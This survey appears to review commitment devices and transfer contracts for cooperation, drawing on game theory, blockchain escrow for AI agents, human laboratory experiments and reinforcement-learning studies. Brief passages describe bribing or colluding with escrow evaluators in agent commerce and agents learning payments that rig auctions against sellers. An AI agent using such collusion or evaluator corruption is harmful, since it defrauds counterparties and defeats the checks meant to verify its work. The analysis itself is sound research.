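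Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that a single contract makes its owner a Stackelberg leader. With two contracts, the first can depend on the content of the second, which is more powerful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produces cooperation without any transfer. Row deploys a program that cooperates if Column's program commits to cooperating, and defects otherwise. Column gets 2 by committing and at most 1 by not committing. Row can't do better, because Column would refuse to cooperate while Row defects, which would leave Column with 0. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) develops a similar idea for investments, where escrowed deposits and automated transfers can back each player's plan for responding to the others. Such plans can support efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the base game.

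The same power can undermine a contract that looks safe. Landis and Schwartzbach analyze two escrow designs for a sale. In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the program compares the item with the fingerprint. A buyer who disputes a genuine item loses the deposit.

Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 5 and the deposit is 2. The buyer gains 5 from an ordinary sale. But the seller can first deploy a program that delivers the item only if the buyer commits to a false dispute. The buyer then gains 3 by complying and nothing by refusing. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so only a seller willing to hurt the buyer for no extra profit would do this. Still, the designers of the escrow had meant to rule this outcome out.

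In the second design, an outside arbitrator settles disputes, and each side must put down a deposit to fight one. Because the arbitrator sometimes makes mistakes, the seller might lose the sale in a false dispute and so has no reason to provoke one. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this design keeps its original equilibrium whichever player commits first. They warn that contracts already running on major blockchains may be open to attacks of the first kind.

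Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method of checking for such attacks with two contracts, in games where players move in turn and see every earlier move. With no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a legal remedy, a contract that forbids the parties to make any others. A court could enforce that between known companies, but on an open blockchain a player can deploy another program from a new account.

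### Payment systems for AI agents in 2026

By late 2026, AI agents could pay one another through several systems, but most covered only part of what an outcome-conditional contract needs. One is x402, a protocol for making payments over HTTP, which web browsers use to request pages. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes two ways x402 payments reach an agent. Some go directly to the agent's wallet, whatever the agent does next. Others go to a shared escrow program, which deducts fees and later pays the agent.

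The escrow version is closer to a contract on outcomes. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describes how it works. A client puts the budget into escrow and a provider submits the work. Only an evaluator can then mark the job complete. If the evaluator rejects the work or the deadline passes, the client gets the money back.

Two of these jobs could reproduce the 1.5 contract. Row would fund a job that pays Column 1.5 for cooperating, and Column would fund one that pays Row 1.5 for cooperating. The payments cancel if both cooperate, and both budgets return to their owners if both defect. If only Row cooperates, Row collects 1.5 from Column. Because the jobs are separate, the player who funds second could offer 1.1 instead of 1.5. Both would still cooperate, but the second player would end with 2.4 and the first with 1.6. A program that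 activates both jobs together would prevent this.

Other designs handle work whose price or delivery date isn't fixed at the start. In *TrustedARI* (2026), the client deposits the maximum budget before work begins. The program later checks a cryptographic proof of the bill, takes the fee and returns the rest. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes rules for refundable purchases with delayed delivery.

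Evaluators are the weak point of these escrow systems. A Column that defects would pay up to 1.5 for a false report that it had cooperated. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists bribery among four possible attacks. In the other three, an attacker secretly controls both the provider and the evaluator, floods the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or slips a malicious evaluator into a job. A participant in the public discussion of *ERC-8183* suggested that evaluators put up a stake that they lose for bad judgments, and noted that the stake must exceed the gain from corruption. By the earlier formula, if half of all false reports are detected, a bribe of 1.5 requires a stake above 3.

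Judging the outcome remains harder than transferring the payment. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems and standards from this field and finds that none fully ensures that accepted work meets the agreed terms. Seven give partial assurance or rely on extra conditions, and five give none. Those five include the payment protocols x402, AP2 and MPP, which authorize payments without checking the work. Under ERC-8183, a provider who did the job properly also has no guaranteed way to get paid if the evaluator refuses to approve the work.

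### Who is bound when an agent signs

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it for the 1.5. The debt generally falls on the person or company that uses the agent. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets electronic agents form a contract with each other even if no human reviewed the terms. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The case concerned negligent misinformation rather than a contract, but the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The law is less settled when an agent agrees to something its user never authorized.

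Liability helps only if the other side can find the user. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that agent identities on these open systems may not correspond to a verified person or company. A good reputation gives an agent something to lose, but it also attracts larger jobs, which makes a single act of cheating more profitable. If Column is anonymous and can start again under a new name, Row should rely only on Column's deposit, which has to exceed 1/q.

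The user's liability also doesn't deter the agent directly. If a company has told its agent to maximize sales and the contract payments come out of a different budget, the agent may defect every time while the company pays. The payment has to count in the goal the agent pursues. Reinforcement learning experiments do this by changing the agent's reward, but a company has to arrange it deliberately.

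### Changing the deal after play

Even an enforceable contract can be ineffective if both players would rather change it afterward. Jackson and Wilkie point out that this isn't a problem for payments between players. Once Column has defected and owes Row 1.5, anything Column saves, Row loses, so no change suits both of them.

Destroying money is different because both players can gain by cancelling it. If the contract requires a lone defector to burn 1.5 and Column defects, the payoffs would be 0 for Row and 1.5 for Column. Both would do better to cancel the burning and split the 1.5 equally, which would give Row 0.75 and Column 2.25. If Column expects this, it will gain more by defecting than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With an equal split, the contract would have to require burning more than 2 to deter defection, whereas more than 1 would be enough if the burning couldn't be cancelled.

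This affects the staged promises in the previous section. After five rounds, a lone defector there had to burn 1.25. If the players could renegotiate and share that sum, the defector would end with about 2.4, and mutual cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. A program that automatically burns the money avoids this problem, as long as the players can't cancel it. But then they also can't cancel it for a good reason, such as a storm that kept Column from doing its part.

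### Losses that money does not cover

Transferable utility can fail for either the payer or the recipient. Suppose Column is so rich that each unit of money is worth only 0.1 to it, while the payoffs in the base game still measure what it cares about. Paying 1.5 then lowers Column's utility by only 0.15. Defecting against a cooperator yields 2.85 after the payment, so Column defects and pays. Only a payment above 10 would make Column cooperate. A fixed fine in a contract between a large company and a small one can fail to deter the large company for the same reason.

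It also matters that the lone cooperator receives the transfer, because this compensation rules out mutual defection as an equilibrium. Suppose instead that a lone defector loses a license worth 1.5 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, because a lone defector gets only 1.5. But mutual defection is now an equilibrium too, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 and would get 1 by defecting.

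For some harms, no compensation is adequate. If Column's defection would expose Row's medical records or injure someone, a required payment can give Column a reason not to defect, but it can't undo the damage if Column defects anyway or makes a mistake. In such cases, Row is better off if Column can't take the action at all, for example because Column never gets access to the records.

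## Experiments with people

In a laboratory, the experimenter sees every choice and enforces the payments. The open questions are whether people make the offers that theory predicts and whether they cooperate after receiving them. Most of these experiments use the compensation mechanism, which Varian (1994) proposed in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player names an amount they will pay the other for cooperating. Both then see the two binding offers and choose whether to cooperate.

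### Offers that reward only the other player

These are unilateral offers in which a player can pay only for the other's cooperation. In the two-donor game, this restriction is enough to restore the deal that unrestricted offers eliminated.

In the last stage, if Column contributes, Row gets 4 by not contributing and 2 by contributing, so Row needs a promise of at least 2 to contribute. If Column doesn't contribute, a promise of 1 is enough. The same is true for Column. In the first stage, Column's contribution is worth 3 to a contributing Row, who gets 2 instead of −1. Row is therefore willing to pay the 2 that Column needs and has no reason to pay more. Each player offers 2, both contribute, and the payments cancel.

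With unrestricted offers, Row could profitably break this deal by also paying Column for Row's own contribution, which the compensation mechanism doesn't allow. If Row simply cuts its offer to 1.1, the payoffs are:

| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2.9, 1.1 | 1, 2 |
| Row does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row never loses by contributing and gains 1 by it if Column doesn't contribute. Column can therefore count on Row to contribute, and keeps its own money because that gets it 2 instead of 1.1. This leaves Row with 1. If Column contributes, Row gets the same payoff either way, which allows a second equilibrium in which Column contributes alone. Column can remove this equilibrium by offering 2.01 instead of 2.

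The mechanism can still fail in very lopsided games. If one player has to pay out much more than they collect, they may be better off if both defect.

### How far cooperation rose

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran the first test of the mechanism in this game:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
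| Row defects | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Whatever the other player does, Row gains 3 by defecting and Column gains 4. Row should therefore offer Column 4 for cooperating, and Column should offer Row 3, which leaves both indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If offers must be whole numbers, there is a second equilibrium in which each player offers 1 more, making cooperation strictly dominant.

The subjects played against randomly chosen partners for 15 rounds without offers and then 25 rounds with offers. Cooperation rose from 26 percent to 50.5 percent. According to *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa, 2018), about a third of the subjects had difficulty reaching the equilibrium even after 20 repetitions.

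Some of the rise in cooperation could be a fresh-start effect, since the phase with offers always came second. In *Contracting in the trust game* (Bracht, 2010), cooperation jumped at the start of a second phase even in a control group whose game had not changed.

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, avoided this problem by using separate groups. They recruited 144 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, mostly with high grades or in mathematics and science. Each student played one of three games for 25 rounds, with a new role and partner drawn at random each time. For each game, 32 students could make offers and 16 could not. The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first:

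| | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Column cooperates | Both defect | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 40, 52 | 8, 60 | 52, 8 | 28, 24 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 32, 52 | 4, 60 | 40, 8 | 20, 24 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 44, 36 | 8, 44 | 52, 0 | 32, 28 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

Cooperation was lowest in Game 3, where moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises welfare by only 20 cents, compared with 40 in Games 1 and 2. The smaller gain may be the reason, but three games are too few to be sure. Game 2 is also the only game in which the same range of offers works for both players, which may make a suitable pair of offers easier to find. Both players offered 9 on 27 occasions in that game, and 23 of those ended in mutual cooperation.

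The largest rise in cooperation came at Osaka University, where Saijo and colleagues used a symmetric game. Mutual cooperation paid 14 each and mutual defection 10 each, while a lone defector got 17 and a lone cooperator 7. Participants played 19 rounds, each with a new partner. The 20 people who played without offers cooperated 7.9 percent of the time, and none of their 190 pairings ended in mutual cooperation. The 60 people who used the compensation mechanism cooperated 75.2 percent of the time.

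### When each player has to trust the other

In all three Santa Barbara games, a player gains more by defecting when the other player defects than when the other player cooperates. Offers in the range theory predicts therefore make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

In Game 1, Row gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator and 20 by defecting against a defector. If Column offers H, cooperating earns Row H − 12 more than defecting when Column cooperates, and 20 − H less when Column defects. To expect to earn more by cooperating, Row must believe that Column will cooperate with probability above (20 − H)/8.

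| Column's offer | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Subgame perfection rules out mutual defection after the predicted offers in this game. Column would get only 24 from mutual defection. By offering 21 to Row instead, Column would make cooperating dominant for Row and get at least 39. But Charness and colleagues doubted that many players would reason that far.

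The students' choices broadly fit the table. About 68 percent of the offer pairs were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when the offers just reached the threshold than when they were too small, and another 18 to 38 points higher when they exceeded it. Among the pairs that were large enough, each extra cent a player stood to receive raised that player's chance of cooperating by 3 to 4 points.

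Small offers therefore account for some of the missing cooperation but far from all of it. Even when both offers were in the predicted range and above the threshold, both players cooperated only 69 percent of the time in Game 1, 64 percent in Game 2 and 33 percent in Game 3.

Distrust is one explanation, and resentment is another. Charness and colleagues liken a bare-minimum offer to a zero offer in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Both explanations predict more cooperation after larger offers. Since the players chose the offers themselves, a generous offer may also have signaled that the player making it planned to cooperate. The experiment can't separate these effects.

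The amount that players had offered had no detectable effect on whether they themselves cooperated. This is hard to reconcile with careful reasoning about the other player, because a larger offer from Row makes Column more likely to cooperate, which should make Row more willing to cooperate too.

The balance between the offers mattered as well. These are the rates of mutual cooperation after offers in the predicted range and above the threshold:

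| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers were equal | 94% | 73% | 40% |
| Offers narrowed the gap in payoffs | 65% | 71% | 40% |
| Offers widened the gap in payoffs | 60% | 55% | 25% |

The 94 percent figure comes from only 17 pairs. Still, if players simply disliked inequality, offers that narrowed the gap would have been the most effective, and they weren't. Narrowing the gap also encouraged only the player who gained from it. Equal offers may have worked because they were an obvious point to agree on, or because they left the original payoffs from cooperation unchanged.

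### What people do when they are indifferent

Trust matters much less in the Osaka game, because a player gains 3 by defecting rather than cooperating, whatever the other player does. An offer of 4 makes cooperating the dominant strategy for the player who receives it, and an offer of 3 leaves that player indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

When both players offered 3, they almost always cooperated anyway. Only 5 of the 106 choices in these 53 pairs were defections. Defection was more common when one player offered 4 and the other offered only 3. In 141 such pairs, the player who was offered 4 cooperated, but the player who was offered 3 defected in 83 of them.

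Indifference alone can't explain this contrast. In both situations, a player who was offered 3 earns the same from either action, and defecting lowers the partner's earnings by 4. But the player who offered 4 is behind if both cooperate, with 13 against the partner's 15. Defecting changes that to 13 against 11. Many people seem to have punished a partner who had offered less than they had, at least when punishing didn't lower their own earnings. The counts are also consistent with another explanation, that people who would themselves defect when indifferent expected the same of others and offered 4 for that reason.

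Either way, an extra unit seems well worth paying. A player who offers exactly the break-even amount saves 1 and risks losing 4.

### Offers from one side only

Bracht used a trust game that doesn't require two matching offers. An investor can keep 2 or give it to an allocator, who receives 8. The allocator then keeps all 8 or splits it equally. Before the investor decides, the allocator can promise to pay the investor for investing. An offer of 2 lets the investor break even if the allocator keeps the 8, and an offer of 3 makes investing better whatever the allocator does.

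The 240 participants played five rounds without offers, followed by ten in which the largest permitted offer varied by group:

| Largest offer allowed | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split the proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 55.7% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 13.5% |

Only the group that could offer 3 invested significantly more than the group without offers. Even in that group, the average offer was 1.9 in the first five of these rounds and 2.1 in the last five, so many allocators offered no more than the break-even amount of 2. An investor who dislikes unequal outcomes can object by turning down an offer of 2, which denies the allocator 6 and loses the investor nothing.

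Bracht also tested for crowding out, the idea that payment makes people less willing to cooperate without it. The strong version predicts that even an offer too small to change anyone's incentives will reduce cooperation. The data on investors give this little support, since investment didn't fall when the largest offer was 1. But allocators split far less often once they could offer 2 or more. This could be crowding out, or allocators may have felt that they had already paid their share, since one who pays 2 and then splits ends with 2 while the investor ends with 6.

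### Paying in advance or rejecting afterward

People may also find the compensation mechanism hard to think through. In *Does the Varian Mechanism Work?*, Hamaguchi, Mitani and Saijo (2003) tested a more complicated form of it on emissions trading and found that it did not work as theory predicts. In Varian's general version, the parties name prices for a harmful activity, and a penalty applies if their prices differ. In theory even a small penalty is enough, but in the laboratory its size strongly affected what people did.

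Saijo and colleagues compared the compensation mechanism with a much simpler procedure they call the approval mechanism. Players first choose whether to cooperate. Each then sees the other's choice and approves or rejects it. If both approve, they receive the ordinary payoffs. If either rejects, both receive 10, as if they had both defected. This resembles a consent contract, except that players consent after acting.

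Another 60 people used this mechanism in the same 19-round design:

| | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the compensation mechanism | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| Cooperation with the approval mechanism | 90% | 93.2% |

The approval figures count only cooperation that neither player rejected in the second stage. In theory, two players who both cooperated could reject each other, as with the mutual refusals of consent contracts, but this never happened in 570 pairings. All 32 people who cooperated alone rejected the result, which raised their payoff from 7 to 10.

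Saijo and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier reasoning. Under the approval mechanism, players have only four situations to consider after the first stage, whereas under the compensation mechanism they have many possible pairs of offers to consider. But the approval mechanism also makes cooperating safe, because a lone cooperator can get 10 by rejecting. The experiment changed both features together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

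That safety depends on being able to undo what the players did, which is easy for contributions to a joint fund but impossible for fish that have already been landed.

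## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent starts out acting almost at random. Over thousands or millions of rounds, it does more of whatever has brought it the most reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent's payoff is always 1 higher if it defects than if it cooperates, so both Row and Column learn to defect. If both start by cooperating half the time, their average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Neither agent can learn from its own trials why its payoff fell, because the payoff falls only when the other agent defects more often. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) note that there is much evidence that learners reach the Nash equilibrium in social dilemmas, though no theorem guarantees it.

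Most attempts to fix this with payments or promises date from 2020 to 2024. They used agents that learned each game from scratch.

### Gifts that fade away

The simplest idea is to let agents reward one another during play. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tests this in Harvest, where ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 time steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam that gives away a reward of 1, split among the agents in range.

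One set of experiments compared three rules for gifts. Under the first, the giver lost what it gave. Under the other two, gifts came from a separate budget that the giver couldn't spend on itself. This budget was 40 per episode under one rule and 1 for every two apples collected under the other.

Without gifts, the agents learned to pick apples greedily, and their returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500. Agents with gift budgets did no better. When gifts reduced the giver's own reward, returns dipped only briefly and peaked nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the other groups.

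But generosity explains only part of this. During training, agents sometimes act at random, so they gave some gifts by accident and lost reward. Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned to remove anyone standing in front of them to avoid such losses. They were therefore already good at firing the beam when the orchard became overcrowded. The agents also seem to have used gifts to encourage restraint for a while. In tests with both beams switched off, they still became greedy, but more slowly than the others.

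By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving gifts under all three rules, and all the groups reached similar results. This fits the earlier proof that giving is always worse than not giving in a one-shot game, though gifts can still affect how agents learn without changing their best strategy.

Gifts can be enough to bring about cooperation if it is already an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues used a game in which two agents either hunt or forage. Hunting together brings the most food, but hunting alone carries a heavy penalty, so agents often learn to forage. When the agents could give each other gifts, they compensated each other early in training, which made hunting less risky. They learned to hunt together and then no longer needed gifts to keep doing so.

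### Promised actions

Hughes and colleagues let agents promise actions instead of rewards. In their game, three players each start with five chips of their own color. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, which is shared if players tie.

If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third. Two players who give each other their chips get half each, but either can do better by accepting chips and giving none back. Independent learners soon stopped giving chips. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's moves, the copied learner began to give chips, because the program would give one back.

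The contracts let ordinary learners make this kind of exchange. At every step, each agent could propose a partner, an action for itself and an action for the partner. If two agents proposed the same deal, the environment allowed them to take only the agreed actions. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, those two consistently shared the prize and shut out the third. When all three could, each competed to be in the winning pair, and rewards during training became more erratic.

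The prize is always 1, so these contracts did not raise total welfare. They moved welfare from the excluded player to the two who signed, which shows that a contract can help everyone who signs it and still harm someone outside it.

In a second version, agents could break a contract. They had six time steps to do what they had promised and received a penalty of 1 if they failed. This made contracts harder to learn, because agents at first acted almost at random and often broke their promises. They learned that signing led to penalties and stopped making promises before they had become able to keep them. The researchers solved this by giving a randomly chosen contract at least a 50 percent chance of being proposed during training. The agents first agreed to throw chips away, which they were already doing, and only later agreed to exchange them.

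A contract over actions solves the Prisoner's Dilemma directly, since each player can trade its cooperation for the other's. It is less useful when only one player has something to offer, as when one agent cleans a river for the others' benefit.

### Shares in one another's rewards

*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) let agents trade shares of their future rewards, so they could themselves arrange the reward exchange described earlier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping half their rewards would give Row and Column the same payoffs as the 1.5 contract.

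The agents in that study learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the river-cleaning game Cleanup. An agent that holds shares in the others gains from cleaning because it receives part of their reward for collecting apples. The paper suggests that learning to keep such shares may be easier than learning to punish others each time they misbehave.

It leaves open whether agents can always find a stable allocation of shares, and the Prisoner's Dilemma gives one reason for doubt. If only Row gives up shares, a defecting Row must hand over more than half its reward to get Column to cooperate, which leaves Row with slightly less than 1.5. If Row instead paid Column just over 1 for cooperating, it could keep almost 2. Shares work better as an equal swap, which requires both agents to agree.

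### Learning to propose and accept contracts

Haupt and colleagues combined consent with payments for particular actions. They added a negotiation before the game, using the veto procedure described earlier. The proposer's first action is to choose the terms of a contract, and the other agents' first action is to accept or refuse it. An accepted contract applies for the rest of the game.

The researchers chose what each contract could reward or penalize, and the agents chose the amount. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* tested the idea in five games:

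| Game | The dilemma | Who pays under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | Defectors pay the others |
| Public Goods | Each agent gains by contributing less | Agents who hold back pay the others |
| Harvest | Picking too many apples stops them regrowing | An agent that picks where apples are scarce pays the others |
| Cleanup | Cleaning helps everyone but takes time away from picking | The others pay the agent that cleans |
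| Emergency Merge | Cars lose time by letting an ambulance through | The ambulance pays the cars |

In Cleanup, suppose four agents sign a contract that pays 0.15 for each piece of waste removed. When A removes a piece, A receives 0.15, and B, C and D each pay 0.05. An apple is worth 1, so each payer gains if it gets more than one extra apple for every 20 pieces A removes. A gains if 0.15 is more than it could earn by picking apples in the time it takes to remove a piece. One agent can therefore specialize in cleaning without giving up its own reward.

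Agents trained in the ordinary way struggle to learn the negotiation, for much the same reason that Hughes and colleagues had trouble with breakable contracts. A good contract brings little benefit until the agents have learned how to play under it, but they get no practice under contracts they refuse. The problem is worse in larger groups. If each agent other than the proposer accepts at random half the time, a contract takes effect in half of games with two agents but in only 1 of 128 games with eight.

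The solution was a training method called MOCA, short for Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning. It has two phases:

1. The method skips the negotiation and puts randomly chosen contracts into force. Each agent sees the terms and learns to maximize its own reward under them. It ends up with one policy that covers the whole range of contracts.
2. The method freezes those policies and trains the agents only to propose and to vote. They can now discover what a contract is worth, because everyone already knows how to play under it.

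The name comes from multi-objective learning, in which one agent prepares for many possible goals. Here, each contract gives the agent a slightly different goal.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. The baselines were independent learners, agents that could give gifts, agents that learned contracts without MOCA, and a single controller trained to maximize everyone's combined reward. The controller has no conflict of interest, but it must choose actions for all the agents at once. This can be hard to learn, so its score is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit.

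Agents with contracts and MOCA generally achieved higher welfare than independent learners or agents that could only give gifts. The paper shows welfare in bar charts without exact figures, so the results are best read as comparisons. The comparison with gifts is the most informative, because contracts and gifts both move reward between agents, but only a contract fixes the payment beforehand.

However, the researchers already knew that cleaning the river was the useful act in Cleanup, and they wrote a contract that rewarded it. The agents only had to find a size of reward that everyone would accept, so the results don't show that the agents could have identified the problem themselves.

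The four methods have different effects on the incentives in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and in Cleanup:

| Method | Row's gain from defecting | Reward for an agent that cleans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts during play | 1 | Only if others choose to give |
| Swapping half of all rewards | −0.5 | Part of what others earn from apples |
| Contract over actions | Defecting is impossible once both sign | Only actions that others promise in return |
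| Contract with a 1.5 transfer for defecting | −0.5 | A transfer for cleaning can pay per piece of waste |

### People who pay while their algorithms play

In these experiments, the agents that played the game also decided on any gifts or contracts. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) gives the decision about payments to the people or companies that use the agents. They first choose what their agents will pay other agents after each outcome. The agents then play the same game many times and learn from the changed payoffs. Online advertising already works partly like this, since companies use software to bid for them in huge numbers of auctions.

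The paper is theoretical and covers any "no-regret" learning algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm does at least as well on average as it would have by repeating any single action. It learns to respond to payments without reasoning about why another agent is offering them.

A player who wants to steer the agents to outcome y can use the leader's calculation from earlier, extended to any number of other players. If w(y) is the outcome's welfare and bⱼ(y) is the most that player j could get by changing only their own action, the payer ends with

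w(y) − Σⱼ bⱼ(y).

Paying is worthwhile if this exceeds what the payer would get without payments. The payer can control its own agent by promising a ruinous payment, as Row does in Chicken. The agent soon learns to avoid triggering the payment, so its mistakes cost very little over a long enough run.

If the agents would otherwise settle on the bad equilibrium, the formula gives these results for the four games:

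| Game | What one player can profitably buy | Payer's payoff before and after | Welfare before and after | Highest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The other player cooperates alone | 1 → almost 2 | 2 → 3 | 4 |
| Public Goods | Nothing | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 4.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Both sellers ask 5 | 2 → almost 4 | 4 → 10 | 10 |
| Trust Game | The investor hands over the money | 4 → almost 16 | 8 → 20 | 20 |

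In the Public Goods game, paying another player to contribute is slightly unprofitable, because the payment must be just over 0.5 and the payer gets only 0.5 back from the pool. If the pool doubled contributions instead, the other player would lose a third of a unit by contributing and the payer would gain two thirds, so paying would be worthwhile.

One-sided payments can fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma too. Suppose a lone defector gets 1.8, two cooperators get 1.2 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who paid the other to cooperate alone would keep less than 0.8, and one who paid for mutual cooperation would keep less than 0.6. Both amounts are below the 1 that each player gets when both defect, so neither gains by paying and their agents go on defecting. A joint contract with a transfer above 1 would give both players 1.2.

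Payments are most useful when the best outcome is already an equilibrium but the agents have settled on a worse one. Once the agents reach the best outcome, they need no further payment to stay there, and Kolumbus and colleagues prove that at least one player gains by steering them to it.

These calculations assume that only one player pays. If both can, the payer may be the one who profits. In the two-donor game, Row can get almost 3 by paying Column to contribute alone, as before. To stop Column from doing the same, Row also promises the largest permitted payment whenever Row's own agent contributes. Column can return that money but can't add to it, so it can't persuade Row's agent to contribute. Jackson and Wilkie set no limit on payments, so a player in their version could always outbid such a promise. The limit allows an equilibrium with welfare of 3, out of a possible 4.

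With two players, neither is worse off in any equilibrium of the payment game than if payments were impossible, because a player who was worse off could return all the other's payments and restore the original game. With more players, one player may be unable to undo a deal between the others.

### When the gain comes from somebody else

Auctions are a concrete example of this danger, because the seller isn't part of the bidders' deal. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two bidders value an item at 10 and 5 and bid those amounts, the seller gets 5. But the first bidder can pay the second a tiny amount for bidding zero, while making it ruinous for its own agent to bid anything except 10. The second bidder's agent then learns to bid zero, and the seller gets nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues show that this can be an approximate equilibrium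 with any number of bidders.

In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a common class of learning algorithms settles on a price of 5. Suppose the first bidder now pays the second 2.5 whenever the second bids zero. Neither agent then has reason to bid above 2.5. The resulting averages per auction are:

| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| First bidder | 5 | 5.63 |
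| Second bidder | 0 | 2.5 |
| Seller | 5 | about 1 |
| Total | 10 | about 9.1 |

The total falls because the second bidder now wins about 18 percent of the auctions, although the item is worth less to them. The loss is close to the largest that such payments cause for any pair of values. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the learning agents' bids closely matched the theory.

So the welfare of the players who can make payments may rise while total welfare falls. A contract that ends wasteful competition between two fishing boats can look the same to the agents as one that rigs an auction, even though the two differ in whom else they harm.

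Kolumbus and colleagues assume that everyone knows the payoffs and that payment rules stay fixed long enough for the agents to adapt. They don't model how people would reach an equilibrium in their choice of payments. If two companies kept changing their offers, their agents' behavior might never stabilize.

### Contracts that no agent can break

Because contracts in the MOCA experiments change rewards directly, an agent that defects can't hide what it did, withhold the payment or return under a new name. The results therefore show that agents can learn to use enforceable contracts, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would honor contracts they could break.

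The breakable contracts of Hughes and colleagues come closer. Agents could break a promise but couldn't escape the penalty, and they eventually learned to exchange chips. They exchanged fewer than under contracts that blocked every action except the promised one. The researchers think this was because agents still sometimes broke their promises, so an agent that gave a chip risked getting nothing back.

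An agent in training also doesn't necessarily run out of money. In Harvest, agents whose gifts came out of their own reward at first gave away more than they had collected, and they carried on with totals below zero. A company's agent with an empty account couldn't do that, so a transfer that works in training may be impossible to collect in practice.

The experiments also give agents a lot of practice at one game. MOCA's agents learn to play under a contract by trying it many times before they decide whether to sign. Two companies negotiating a single deal don't get that practice, and an agent trained to choose how much reward to offer for waste removal in Cleanup has learned nothing about what to offer in a different game.

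## How contracts compare with other mechanisms among language models

Reinforcement-learning agents have to train separately for each game and set of rules, which makes it hard to compare contracts with other ways of encouraging cooperation. A language model can read a description of new rules and play by them without retraining. Tewolde and colleagues used this to test the same six models on the four games from the first section with contracts, with three other mechanisms, and with no mechanism.

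### Cooperation without payments

One alternative to contracts is repetition, where the same players meet again and can respond to earlier rounds. In the prompt, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, for an average of five rounds. Suppose Column cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma until Row defects, and defects from then on. Row can expect 10 in total by always cooperating. By defecting from the start, Row would get 3 once and then 1 in each later round, of which there are four on average, for an expected total of 7. Always cooperating gives Row at least as much as defecting from the start if the chance of another round is at least one half.

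Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. The basic version showed each partner's last three rounds. The extended version added the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn. In theory the extra information is useful, because a player who defected may have been punishing a cheat, and the basic record doesn't show whether the other player deserved it.

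The third rival is a mediator, a third party to which players may hand their choice of action, with a rule known in advance. In these experiments, the rule could depend only on how many players delegated. A good rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are then:

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
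|---|---|---|---|
| Row delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Row cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

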